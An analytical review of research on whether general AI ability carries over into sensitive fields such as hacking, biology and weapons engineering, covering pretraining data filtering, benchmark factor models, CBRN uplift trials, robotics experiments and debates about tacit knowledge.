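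An experiment outside language comes closest to putting a number on transfer. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences instead of text and left out the proteins of viruses. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation between the two rankings. Between the smallest model, with 8 million parameters, and the largest, with 3 billion, the unfiltered version's correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196. The filtered version's rose by 0.071, so it kept

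0.071 ÷ 0.196 ≈ 36%

of the gain. For non-viral proteins it kept 99%.

About 36% of the improvement on viral proteins therefore came without any viral examples, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 13% to 60%. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and most of the lost performance was on a single family of viruses. This version of the filter also left in non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, so part of the 36% may come from near-copies rather than general knowledge of proteins.

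The losses were largely confined to what the researchers had removed. When they left out only some virus families, predictions for the others suffered little. In the two largest models, filtering also harmed predictions of stability, a physical property of any protein, less than it harmed predictions of viral fitness. We would expect this if general principles transfer and specialised detail does not, but the researchers say only that the pattern is consistent with more transfer on some kinds of prediction than on others.

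### Missing facts and missing ability

A model can fail a test because it lacks the facts or because it lacks the ability to use them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of missing facts. They filtered biology texts that could be misused out of the training data for models of 6.9 billion parameters, then tested the models with questions that serve as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. On one version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, with no apparent loss of general ability.

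O'Brien and colleagues also tested the filtered models on a separate set of questions, this time supplying a passage that contained the answer, and the models did well. They could still use the facts that filtering had removed, once they were given them. The test showed only a modest ability, however, because the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the passage. Answering them took reading comprehension and little expert judgement.

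The difference matters more in engineering, where people work out much of what they need. Suppose that a developer removes every text about clockmaking from a model's training. The model won't know who made a famous clock or what clockmakers call a particular part. But if it has learned mechanics, it can still calculate that a pendulum one metre long takes

2π × √(1 ÷ 9.81) ≈ 2.0 seconds

to swing out and back. On a quiz about clocks it would look ignorant, while on a design problem it might do rather well.

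The tests in these studies, like the quiz, mostly measure recall of facts. A model's loss rises when it cannot predict names and technical terms, and most of the exam questions test factual knowledge. Roland and colleagues found that switching off a subject's module raised the loss mainly on a small set of words specific to the subject, which suggests that the model was missing facts. Shilov and colleagues found a more even rise across biology text, perhaps because they had removed a whole science. Neither result shows whether the model could still reason its way to an answer.

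None of the studies tests engineering or long reasoning from first principles, and most of the models were too small to reason at length about any subject, filtered or not. The studies therefore provide little direct evidence about whether general engineering ability transfers to a controlled field. They are better evidence that a model seldom picks up specialised facts from neighbouring subjects, which is to be expected because a fact such as a drug's name can't be deduced from cell biology.

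Rathi and Radford recognise part of this problem. They point out that their classifier identifies text about medicine, when the real target is text that makes a model better at medicine. They also complain that existing tests focus on knowledge at the expense of capability.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as toxic language. They count engineering facts as precise knowledge. Engineering skill fits neither category well, but a model presumably learns it from a very wide range of texts, so by their reasoning it would be hard to filter out.

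Over-filtering also makes their result harder to interpret. Shilov and colleagues report that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the relevant documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The rest were harmless, and some may have covered neighbouring science that would have helped a model learn the subject. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately accepted such errors because, for a safety measure, missing a dangerous document is worse than losing a harmless one.

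### Broad subjects, narrow subjects and model size

The result also depends on how broadly the developer defines the removed subject. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, concludes that filtering has lasting effects when it covers an entire domain of science or engineering, but not when it covers a niche scientific topic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes filtering as more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

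Transfer would produce this pattern, because filtering out a niche topic leaves many closely related topics in the training text. Leakage would also produce it, since many other documents mention the topic in passing. In either case, a developer that removed only the texts about a weapon and kept those on the surrounding field should expect to remove less of the ability than most of these experiments did.

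Casper and colleagues also cite a filter that proved ineffective in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, and attribute filtering's mixed record partly to how it was implemented. They leave open whether unsafe abilities can emerge from training text that a filter has approved as harmless. The experiments with small models suggest that little emerges this way, at least for factual knowledge.

Filtering might be more or less effective in larger models. Three of the studies found that its effect grows with model size, which suggests that transfer matters less in larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. It could also reverse if better reasoning let a model derive what the filter had removed. The largest model in any of these controlled experiments had 6.9 billion parameters,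 and Roland and colleagues say they have not checked whether their trend continues in frontier models.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The result looks different in a far larger model. In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The model belongs to a class with about 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

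Measured from the predecessor's score, the model kept

(81 − 33) ÷ (90.5 − 33) = 48 ÷ 57.5 ≈ 83%

of the improvement. The protein models kept 36%. If the removal was thorough, most of the new hacking ability came from something other than texts about hacking, and general skill in programming is the obvious candidate. The same scores can look less reassuring for that view, however. The share of tasks the model failed went from 9.5% to 19%, so removing the material doubled its failures.

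The largest doubt is whether the model had already learned about cyberattacks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, meaning that the company trained an existing model further. If Moonshot removed the cyberattack material only from this later training, the model still had whatever K3 had learned about attacks. The later training could then have made it better at using that knowledge, and the 81% would not show that the ability came from neighbouring subjects.

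Moonshot AI used substantially more computation for that additional training than it had for K3, and the training covered hundreds of kinds of tasks. A model that gets better at using tools, checking its work and carrying on after a mistake will probably get better at hacking too, even if no task involves an attack. This would be real transfer, much like the kind that matters for engineering. But on the company's own test of long coding projects, the score rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%. Scores on different tests are not directly comparable, but a five-point gain in coding does not obviously explain a 48-point gain in hacking.

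Removal may also have been incomplete. Explaining how to fix a security flaw usually requires explaining the flaw, so material about defence contains a good deal about attack. Casper and colleagues give defence and attack as an example of abilities so closely intertwined that researchers don't yet know how well filtering can limit one without the other.

The Kimi result fits the idea that general competence carries over into a sensitive field, and it is the only one here from a model close to the frontier. It is not a controlled experiment, because the new model and its predecessor differ in much more than the missing texts. Hacking is also unusually close to ordinary programming, since both consist largely of reading, writing and running code. Even a controlled experiment on hacking would be weak evidence about nuclear or missile engineering, which require more specialized facts and where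 a model cannot check its answers by running them.

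## Whether general test scores predict performance in a sensitive domain

The filtering experiments changed what a model learned, but an evaluator judging a finished commercial model can't do that and often has little besides its scores on public tests. Researchers compare many models across many tests to find out how well such scores predict ability in a sensitive field.

### The common-factor model

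Psychologists met this problem long ago, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They describe the pattern with a common-factor model, which splits a score into parts:

domain score = loading × general ability + domain-specific ability + error.

A test's loading is how strongly it depends on general ability. Error covers luck, ambiguous questions and mistakes in the answer key. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) applies this kind of statistical model to AI, with benchmarks in place of mental tests and language models in place of people. Kearns also explains how to show that a domain-specific ability exists. For example, mathematics tests should correlate with one another, and more strongly than they do with a geography quiz. If all the tests correlate equally with one another, the scores are no evidence of a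 separate mathematical ability, however well the models do at mathematics.

Suppose that general ability has a correlation of 0.8 with scores on a bridge-inspection test. The share of the variance in the test scores that general ability accounts for is the square of the correlation:

0.8² = 0.64, or 64%,

which leaves 36% unexplained. That 36% mixes domain-specific ability with error. If the same models sat the test twice and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.9, about 10% of the variance would be error and the other 26% would be specific to bridge inspection.

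A correlation of 0.8 sounds high, but it predicts an individual model's score rather loosely. Say the average score is 50, with a standard deviation of 15. A model one standard deviation above average in general ability has a predicted score of

50 + 0.8 × 15 = 62.

The standard deviation around that prediction is √0.36 × 15 = 9, so about 95% of such models will score between 44 and 80. If a developer set a capability threshold at 70, almost one in five of these models would exceed it.

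### How closely benchmark scores move together

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made an early attempt to connect general scores with hazardous knowledge. They combined twelve ordinary benchmarks into one capabilities score, which captured 71% of the variance among 26 chat models. They then compared it with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber threats. The correlations were between 0.81 and 0.88. (They appear in the paper with a minus sign, because Ren and colleagues reversed the test so that a higher score meant a safer model.)

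Those figures are about what one would expect if hazardous knowledge, as this test measured it, were an ordinary academic subject. The twelve general benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. In a common-factor model where every test has the same loading, the correlation between two tests is the loading squared, so the typical loading would be √0.675 ≈ 0.82.

The models in that study are now very old, but later work finds a similar pattern. The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

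Epoch AI uses this agreement to build its Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models' abilities and tests' difficulties on the same scale. Models that took several tests link those tests, so the index can compare two models that never took the same one.

The share of variance in scores that one dimension captures depends heavily on which tests and models are included. It is 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which covers 19 models on five well-known benchmarks, but only about half in Epoch AI's much more varied collection. Even in the first study, one pair of tests, on writing code and on hard general knowledge, has a correlation of just 0.04. Some of the study's correlations are based on as few as five models, so this low one may be due to chance.

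Old models also inflate the figures. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between tests whose results span a long period. An evaluator usually wants to compare current models with each other. Suppose that the correlation of 0.8 in the bridge example came from a wide range of models, and that general ability varies only a third as much among the current ones. The variance due to general ability falls to 0.64 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.07 while the other 0.36 stays the same. The correlation among current models is then

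√(0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.36)) ≈ 0.4.

General ability would account for only about 16% of the differences among the models that the evaluator cares about.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested how well scores on some benchmarks predict scores on another, using 96 model configurations with scores on the same twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work. Zhu hid one of these four at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores. Splitting them into three factors raised this to 81%, though the advantage disappeared with some statistical methods.

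Zhu's result is the best evidence that a general index can predict performance in a field it doesn't include, but the test was fairly easy. When Zhu held out one professional benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors. Someone predicting performance in a sensitive field may have no benchmark so closely related to it.

By contrast, *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) shows that models that do well on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, do not necessarily do well on LMArena, where members of the public vote for the answer they prefer. This is a reason not to rely on a single prestigious test. It is weaker evidence against an index built from dozens of tests, and popularity with voters is a poor measure of engineering competence.

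### What civilian engineering benchmarks show

Leading models now do well on most question-and-answer engineering tests. Zhou, Wang and colleagues' *EngiBench* (2025) found that models performed well below humans on open-ended problems. A year later, leading models score above 80% on the middle of its three levels. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) reports that the strongest models gave near-expert answers in all nine engineering fields it covers, while small models did much worse.

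Newer benchmarks require finished work. *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 85 professional assignments in civil, structural, electrical and mechanical engineering, each with a folder of project documents. The best model scored 50.6%. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) used 26 long tasks in software, physical engineering, machine learning and scientific computing, and the best model scored 54.6%. Both teams rejected tasks that strong models solved easily or made them harder, so these scores understate how well models would do on typical engineering work.

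Five models appear in both studies.

| Model | PLE, best set-up | OWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.3% | 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 43.2% | 24.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 32.0% | 7.0% |

The five models rank in the same order on both benchmarks except that the top two swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. Five models are too few to draw a firm conclusion from that correlation. The gaps between models also differ considerably across the two benchmarks. Gemini 4 Argon trails the leader of the five by 7 points on one and by 20 on the other.

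Results on OWE-Bench show both a general and a domain-specific component. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in all four domains, but second place goes to Claude Opus 5.5 in software, GPT-6 Astra in physical engineering and scientific computing, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in machine learning. Each domain has only five to eight tasks, so some of the differences in second place may be due to chance.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers a more direct comparison with general ability, since it includes a test of computer-aided design. That test has a weight of 0.24 on the general dimension, in the same range as tests of science, mathematics and programming. So engineering scores seem to follow general scores, at least roughly.

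Differences between engineering fields are harder to interpret. The best set-up in PLE averaged 70% on civil engineering and 41% on mechanical, but this gap may reflect easier civil tasks rather than greater ability in civil engineering. In a common-factor model, a domain-specific ability makes an AI model better or worse in a field than its general ability would predict. Finding such an ability requires several AI models that all did the same tasks.

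### Why scores can rise together without transfer

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and developers improve all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

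A made-up example shows how the contingent world imitates the deep one. Four companies train models on pump maintenance and tax law. Learning about pumps does nothing for tax, or the reverse. But each company splits its budget equally, and the companies with larger budgets get better results in both subjects:

| Company | Pumps | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 60 |
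| D | 70 | 70 |

Test scores in two domains can correlate perfectly without any transfer of skill between them. If four companies' AI models showed this pattern on pump and tax tests, anyone could predict a company's pump score from its tax score, but the prediction would fail for a fifth company that spent its whole budget on pumps.

Model size works like the budget in this example. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a proxy for model size. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, according to Zhu's account of the thesis. Many companies no longer publish their models' sizes, so Zhu used release date instead and found that it accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Newer models tend to be trained with more computation, better methods and more varied data, and release date can't separate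 these causes.

Adjusting for model size can also remove real transfer. A larger model may do better in every field because it has learned something general.

Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent view because of a small second dimension in its data. Anthropic's models at the time were unusually good at long tasks with tools and unexceptional at advanced mathematics, which suggests effort spent on one didn't fully carry over to the other. This dimension was only borderline significant, and the models are about a year or more out of date.

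A shared test format can also raise or lower many scores together. A model that is good at eliminating wrong options will do better on multiple-choice tests in every subject. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a higher score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry does not show that a model could help with a real multi-step task. The correlations that Ren and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to test format.

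A model's score on a computer-based engineering test can depend heavily on how it has to operate the software. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 306 tasks in professional engineering software. On tasks where the model types commands, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.3 out of 100, almost equal to the overall leader, Claude Opus 5. On tasks where the model uses screenshots and mouse clicks, it scored 2.0, against 40.5 for Claude Opus 5. An evaluator who saw only the screenshot and mouse results might have concluded that DeepSeek's model knew hardly any engineering.

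Requiring a set procedure also affected whether models succeeded. Gao and colleagues gave models four tasks, each in two versions. Models failed all 28 attempts when they had to pass their work through a fixed series of programs, but succeeded in 13 of 28 when they could reach the same engineering goal by any method.

Models can also overfit to the examples they are given. In OWE-Bench, scores averaged 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the cases models could see while working. Gemini 4 Argon came first on the visible parts of two design tasks but seventh and eighth on the hidden parts.

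A general score can still be useful for deciding which models to test further, as long as the scores keep moving together, whatever the reason. But it could mislead if a model's developer has broken that pattern. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its own field. A screen based on the index could miss that model and flag for further testing a strong general model whose developer had successfully removed its knowledge of the sensitive subject.

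### The July 2026 threshold-exceedance study

Even an accurate prediction of a model's score in a sensitive field would not show how much the model helps people. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and a partner organisation, Nemesys Insights, measured that help in all four CBRN fields, using a model that had not yet been released.

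Researchers invited more than 7,000 people, ended up with 527 non-expert participants, and divided them into three groups within each field. One group wrote a plan for a hypothetical scenario using ordinary web search, then revised it the next day with the model. A control group had only web search and took part for one day. The third group had the model from the start. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

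The researchers measured uplift in two ways. They compared plans written with the model against first-day plans written without it, and compared the revised plans with the same people's originals. They counted uplift as material only if both comparisons showed a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the grading scale.

Uplift differed between the four fields, although in every field enough of the plans written with the model's help contained expert-level instruction to pass the study's threshold. In at least one field, the two measures of uplift moved in opposite directions, so a model can help people write a plan but make an existing one worse, or the reverse. Gupta and colleagues conclude that differences between fields "cannot be predicted from general benchmarks alone", and that evaluators must test each field separately. Amazon added safeguards where the results showed they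 were needed, and retested the model before wider release.

The recommendation is sensible, but the study doesn't test the claim about benchmarks. It used one model, which has the same general score in every field, so the data can't show whether models with higher general scores give more uplift. It does show that a general score alone can't identify the fields in which a model will help. As with civil and mechanical engineering, the differences may come partly from the tasks. The scenarios and the background required of participants differed between fields, and a web search could probably supply more in some fields than in others.

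A finding of no material uplift is also weak evidence that there was none, because the study could easily have missed a benefit smaller than half a standard deviation. Each group had between 35 and 49 people. With about 45 people using the model and 90 in the comparison, the study would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and less after correcting for testing many measures at once.

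The comparison of original and revised plans lacks a control group. Nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so some of the improvement may be due to the extra day of work. Requiring a gain on both measures protects against mistaking practice for uplift but makes real uplift easier to miss.

Gupta and colleagues set several of their thresholds by judgement and expect to recalibrate them as models improve. The study's most basic limitation is that nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are experts' predictions of what would work.

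## From good answers to working results: uplift studies and hands-on skill

The experts in Amazon's study graded plans, but a person can write a good plan without being able to carry it out. For example, someone may know why a piano drifts out of tune and plan a sensible order for tuning the strings, but still fail because a tuner has to turn each pin by a tiny amount and feel whether it will hold. Most benchmarks test knowledge, and Amazon's study tested planning. To test hands-on skill, researchers need real equipment and people to use it.

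The beginner at the piano lacks tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and find hard to write down. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) describes it as "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes a fuller definition by MacKenzie and Spinardi, which covers knowledge that nobody has put into words and that perhaps nobody can.

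How much AI can help depends on whether the expertise is merely unwritten or is a physical skill. If experts have never written something down, a model might do it for them. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) makes that case for tutoring, with an experiment in which novice tutors worked from written accounts of experts' tacit knowledge. But tutoring is a favourable case because tutors work in words anyway. A better explanation may not help much with a physical skill.

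### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with dual-use laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They got safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions.

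Seventy-six of the participants, chosen at random, had internet access but no AI tools. The other 77 had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so they could not block answers to the second group. Everyone had taken a four-hour course in using AI beforehand, and the staff who measured the results did not know which group a sample came from.

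The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people in the AI group managed it and five in the comparison group, so

uplift = 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points.

A gap of one person is very weak evidence of an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

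Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%.

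The secondary results, however, tended to favor the AI group, which did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the unaided group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the unaided group had completed 21 of them. They also pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated the AI group's success rate on a typical task at 1.42 times the unaided rate, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It is still the trial's best single estimate, and it suggests a modest benefit.

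People can get further along and still not finish more often. Take an amateur who is building a wooden boat in five stages. Reading and planning carry the first four, each with an 80% chance of success. The fifth depends on skill with tools and has a 10% chance. The amateur finishes with probability

0.8⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 4.1%.

If a model raises each of the first four stages to 95% and does nothing for the fifth, the figure becomes

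0.95⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 8.1%.

The model has doubled the success rate, but in two groups of 76 that means about six boats with the model and three without it, and most trials of that size would not detect the difference. More than nine in ten of the amateurs who used the model would still not have built a boat.

### Why good models helped so little

The result surprised people because the models had done so well in written tests. Writing for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, notes that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Novices also do well with AI on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models beat novices with only the internet, and sometimes beat experts. The contrast with the laboratory result is clear,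 although the groups were small: ten people without a scientific background did the written tasks, and 47 with scientific training and some programming did the coding ones, mostly one task each.

Part of the explanation is that experts write the benchmark questions, whereas a novice may not ask precisely or spot a wrong answer. In the trial, the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. On another task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and the AI group ordered the right ones no more often than the comparison group.

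People also seem to have needed some information that wasn't in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, did not succeed more often in cell culture, so it isn't clear that heavier use would have improved the result.

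### What carries over to the models of late 2026

The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only for about the last two weeks. All of these models are now several generations old, and the upper limit of 2.62 on their effect does not apply to their successors. Users have also changed, since many more people now work with AI every day. The null result from 2025 therefore offers little reassurance about a model released this autumn, but it is not evidence that newer models give large uplift in a laboratory either. Measuring their effect would require running the trial again.

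Two things do carry over from the trial. The first is its baseline for what novices can do unaided, which experts had disagreed about widely beforehand. The second is that a model can outscore specialists on written tests and still add little to hands-on laboratory work. Later models may have closed that gap, but a higher benchmark score would not show that they had.

According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that developers run on each release. He also stresses that this one covered only novices. Expert teams are harder to recruit, and success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. The lack of experts in the trial is a serious gap for weapons engineering, because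 a state programme employs trained people.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

No engineering study approaches the scale of Hong's trial. The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), in which eight of the company's staff, none of them robotics experts, spent a day trying to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. Anthropic randomly divided them into two teams of four, one with Claude and one without. The teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller, then had to connect their own computers and write a control program, and finally had to make the robot find and return the ball by itself.

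The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six, but neither team's robot fetched the ball autonomously. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors, where false information online misled the other team until the organisers gave it a hint. The team without Claude was faster at some things, including writing its control program, though the program was clumsier to use.

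The study found large uplift where Hong and colleagues found almost none, but it is much weaker evidence. People within a team worked together, so randomly assigning eight people produced only one comparison between teams, and one gifted member could account for much of the difference. All eight used Claude daily, so the team working without it had suddenly lost a familiar tool. Anthropic accepts that the gap would probably be smaller among people less used to AI.

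The work also differed in kind, because the robot could already walk and balance when it arrived. The participants, who were already good programmers, mostly had to find the right documentation and write code. Project Fetch shows that a model can help good programmers control a machine someone else has built. Anthropic itself distinguishes this from designing and building hardware.

The follow-up is more striking. In Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the work alone, while a researcher plugged in a laptop and approved its commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the total times were:

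| | Time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude, August 2025 | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude, August 2025 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | under 10 minutes |

In August 2025, the best Claude model could not do these tasks by itself. Ilie and colleagues write that nobody at Anthropic had made a concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics ability, and that the gain came from general scaling. This is what we would expect if general competence carries over into a neighbouring field, although outsiders cannot check what was in the training data.

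Opus 4.7 still could not bring the ball back, which was the part of the task where it was weakest. It got the robot behind the ball but then pushed the ball with too little control. People using the controller had managed to bring it back after some practice, learning by feel as they watched the ball drift and corrected for it. A colleague with more robotics experience also succeeded in programming the robot to do it.

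### Four engineers who already knew the job

Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, tested much more experienced people. The four robot programmers at AKE Technologies, a small automation company, had between 7 and 14 years' experience with their main software. On the first day, each engineer did half of a set of realistic simulated tasks with an AI agent and half without. Eight weeks later, the three who returned for the second day swapped which half they did with the agent.

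Over both days the engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks in time with the agent and 14 of 21 without it:

uplift = 19% − 67% = −48 percentage points.

Their team leader also rated the agent-assisted work lower on average, except on one task that required a lot of repetitive code, though he knew which work was agent-assisted. The engineers used the agent for everything, even adding or removing a comma, and it kept regenerating long sections of code until it lost track of versions that had been nearly right. They also complained that it had access to the code but not to the conditions in the robot's workspace.

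This doesn't show that AI is useless to experienced engineers. The company used GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model far behind the best now on sale, because customer confidentiality ruled out cloud services and the model could run on a single local graphics processor. The engineers were also new to agents. On the second day, only the engineer who used AI most finished a task with the agent, while the most experienced robot programmer finished none. Fares and Herbold conclude that experience with AI mattered more for success with the agent than experience with robots.

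Together with Project Fetch, this suggests that uplift is largest for people who are fluent with a strong model and new to the field. That conclusion is tentative because the two experiments differ in many ways. But it would also fit Hong's result, since most of his participants were new to the laboratory and had only a short course in using AI.

### How far general training takes a weapons programme

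Scholars of proliferation debated the gap between knowing and doing long before language models existed. MacKenzie and Spinardi used the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons development. If design work stopped and the last designers passed their skills to nobody, the weapons would in an important but qualified sense be "uninvented". A later programme could start again, but it would have to rediscover part of what its predecessors knew. More recently, *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the factors that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

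Writing in The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering work that the physicists had underestimated. The story is usually cited as evidence that book knowledge of physics is not enough, and it does support that view. But since much of what the physicists lacked was engineering skill, it also suggests that AI models with that skill could supply some of what book knowledge leaves out.

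Carrigan found that successful nuclear states educated their own scientists and almost never recruited foreign weapons scientists. They sent many of their own abroad for experience in nuclear laboratories, often under civilian programmes. Most of South Africa's training abroad was limited to peaceful technology. Civilian expertise evidently did carry over, but it was specialised, took years to acquire, and came from working beside people who already had it. Because Carrigan concentrates on states that succeeded or came close, her evidence doesn't show how often the same training didn't lead to weapons.

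Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University is the leading sceptic on biological weapons. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that a programme's success depends on how managers organise the work and on whether people can share what they learn, which secrecy makes harder. Her later article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes a Soviet production site that received extensive written instructions and still needed five years to succeed. It did so only after scientists from the institute that wrote the instructions came to work there, and even then its staff spent three more years adapting the instructions to local conditions.

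Reviewers of her book largely accepted the argument but found gaps in it. The political scientist Jacques Hymans complains in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) that the book never defines success. A programme can disappoint its generals for years and still be able to kill many people. He also asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if it was managed as badly as the book says. Alexander Montgomery adds that a programme with so many other problems is a poor test of whether a new technology helps. That objection also applies to AI, because the failure of badly run organisations is weak evidence about what a well-run one could do with better tools.

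Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, contending that safety assessments relying on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. Tucker, in *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?*, describes scholars who expect "de-skilling", a gradual decline in the tacit knowledge a technology requires. Revill and Jefferson take a middle position, arguing that information technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. This seems the most defensible view, if only because there are several kinds of tacit knowledge, and they need not all erode together. The dispute is also about more than evidence. Spinardi (1998) observes in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* that disagreements over how much tacit knowledge matters tend to follow the interests of those who disagree.

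### Guidance at each step, and machines that do the work

Most of that history concerns written instructions, which can't answer questions. An AI model can watch a task through a camera and respond when something goes wrong, which may change the argument.

Ouagrham-Gormley thinks an AI assistant changes little, because a novice cannot tell whether its advice is right. Even perfect advice does not give the novice the skill or judgement to adapt it to a particular site. Much of what a programme needs also belongs to teams and organisations, so no individual could get it from an assistant.

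The first point fits what happened in Hong's trial, but it depends on how often models are wrong. A beginner who can't check a model's instructions can still follow them if they are good, so the point becomes weaker as models make fewer mistakes.

Her second point is stronger where the model cannot perceive what matters. *Lost in Instructions* (2026) followed blind people who used AI-rewritten manuals to assemble and operate ordinary products. The AI tools often left out how parts feel and where they sit. Participants spent 20–30% of their time asking again, and uploading photos often made the guidance worse. Those omissions would matter less to sighted users. Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) wanted help that was easier to use while their hands were busy, such as spoken guidance with diagrams on a nearby screen, though some disliked the idea of an assistant that interrupts.

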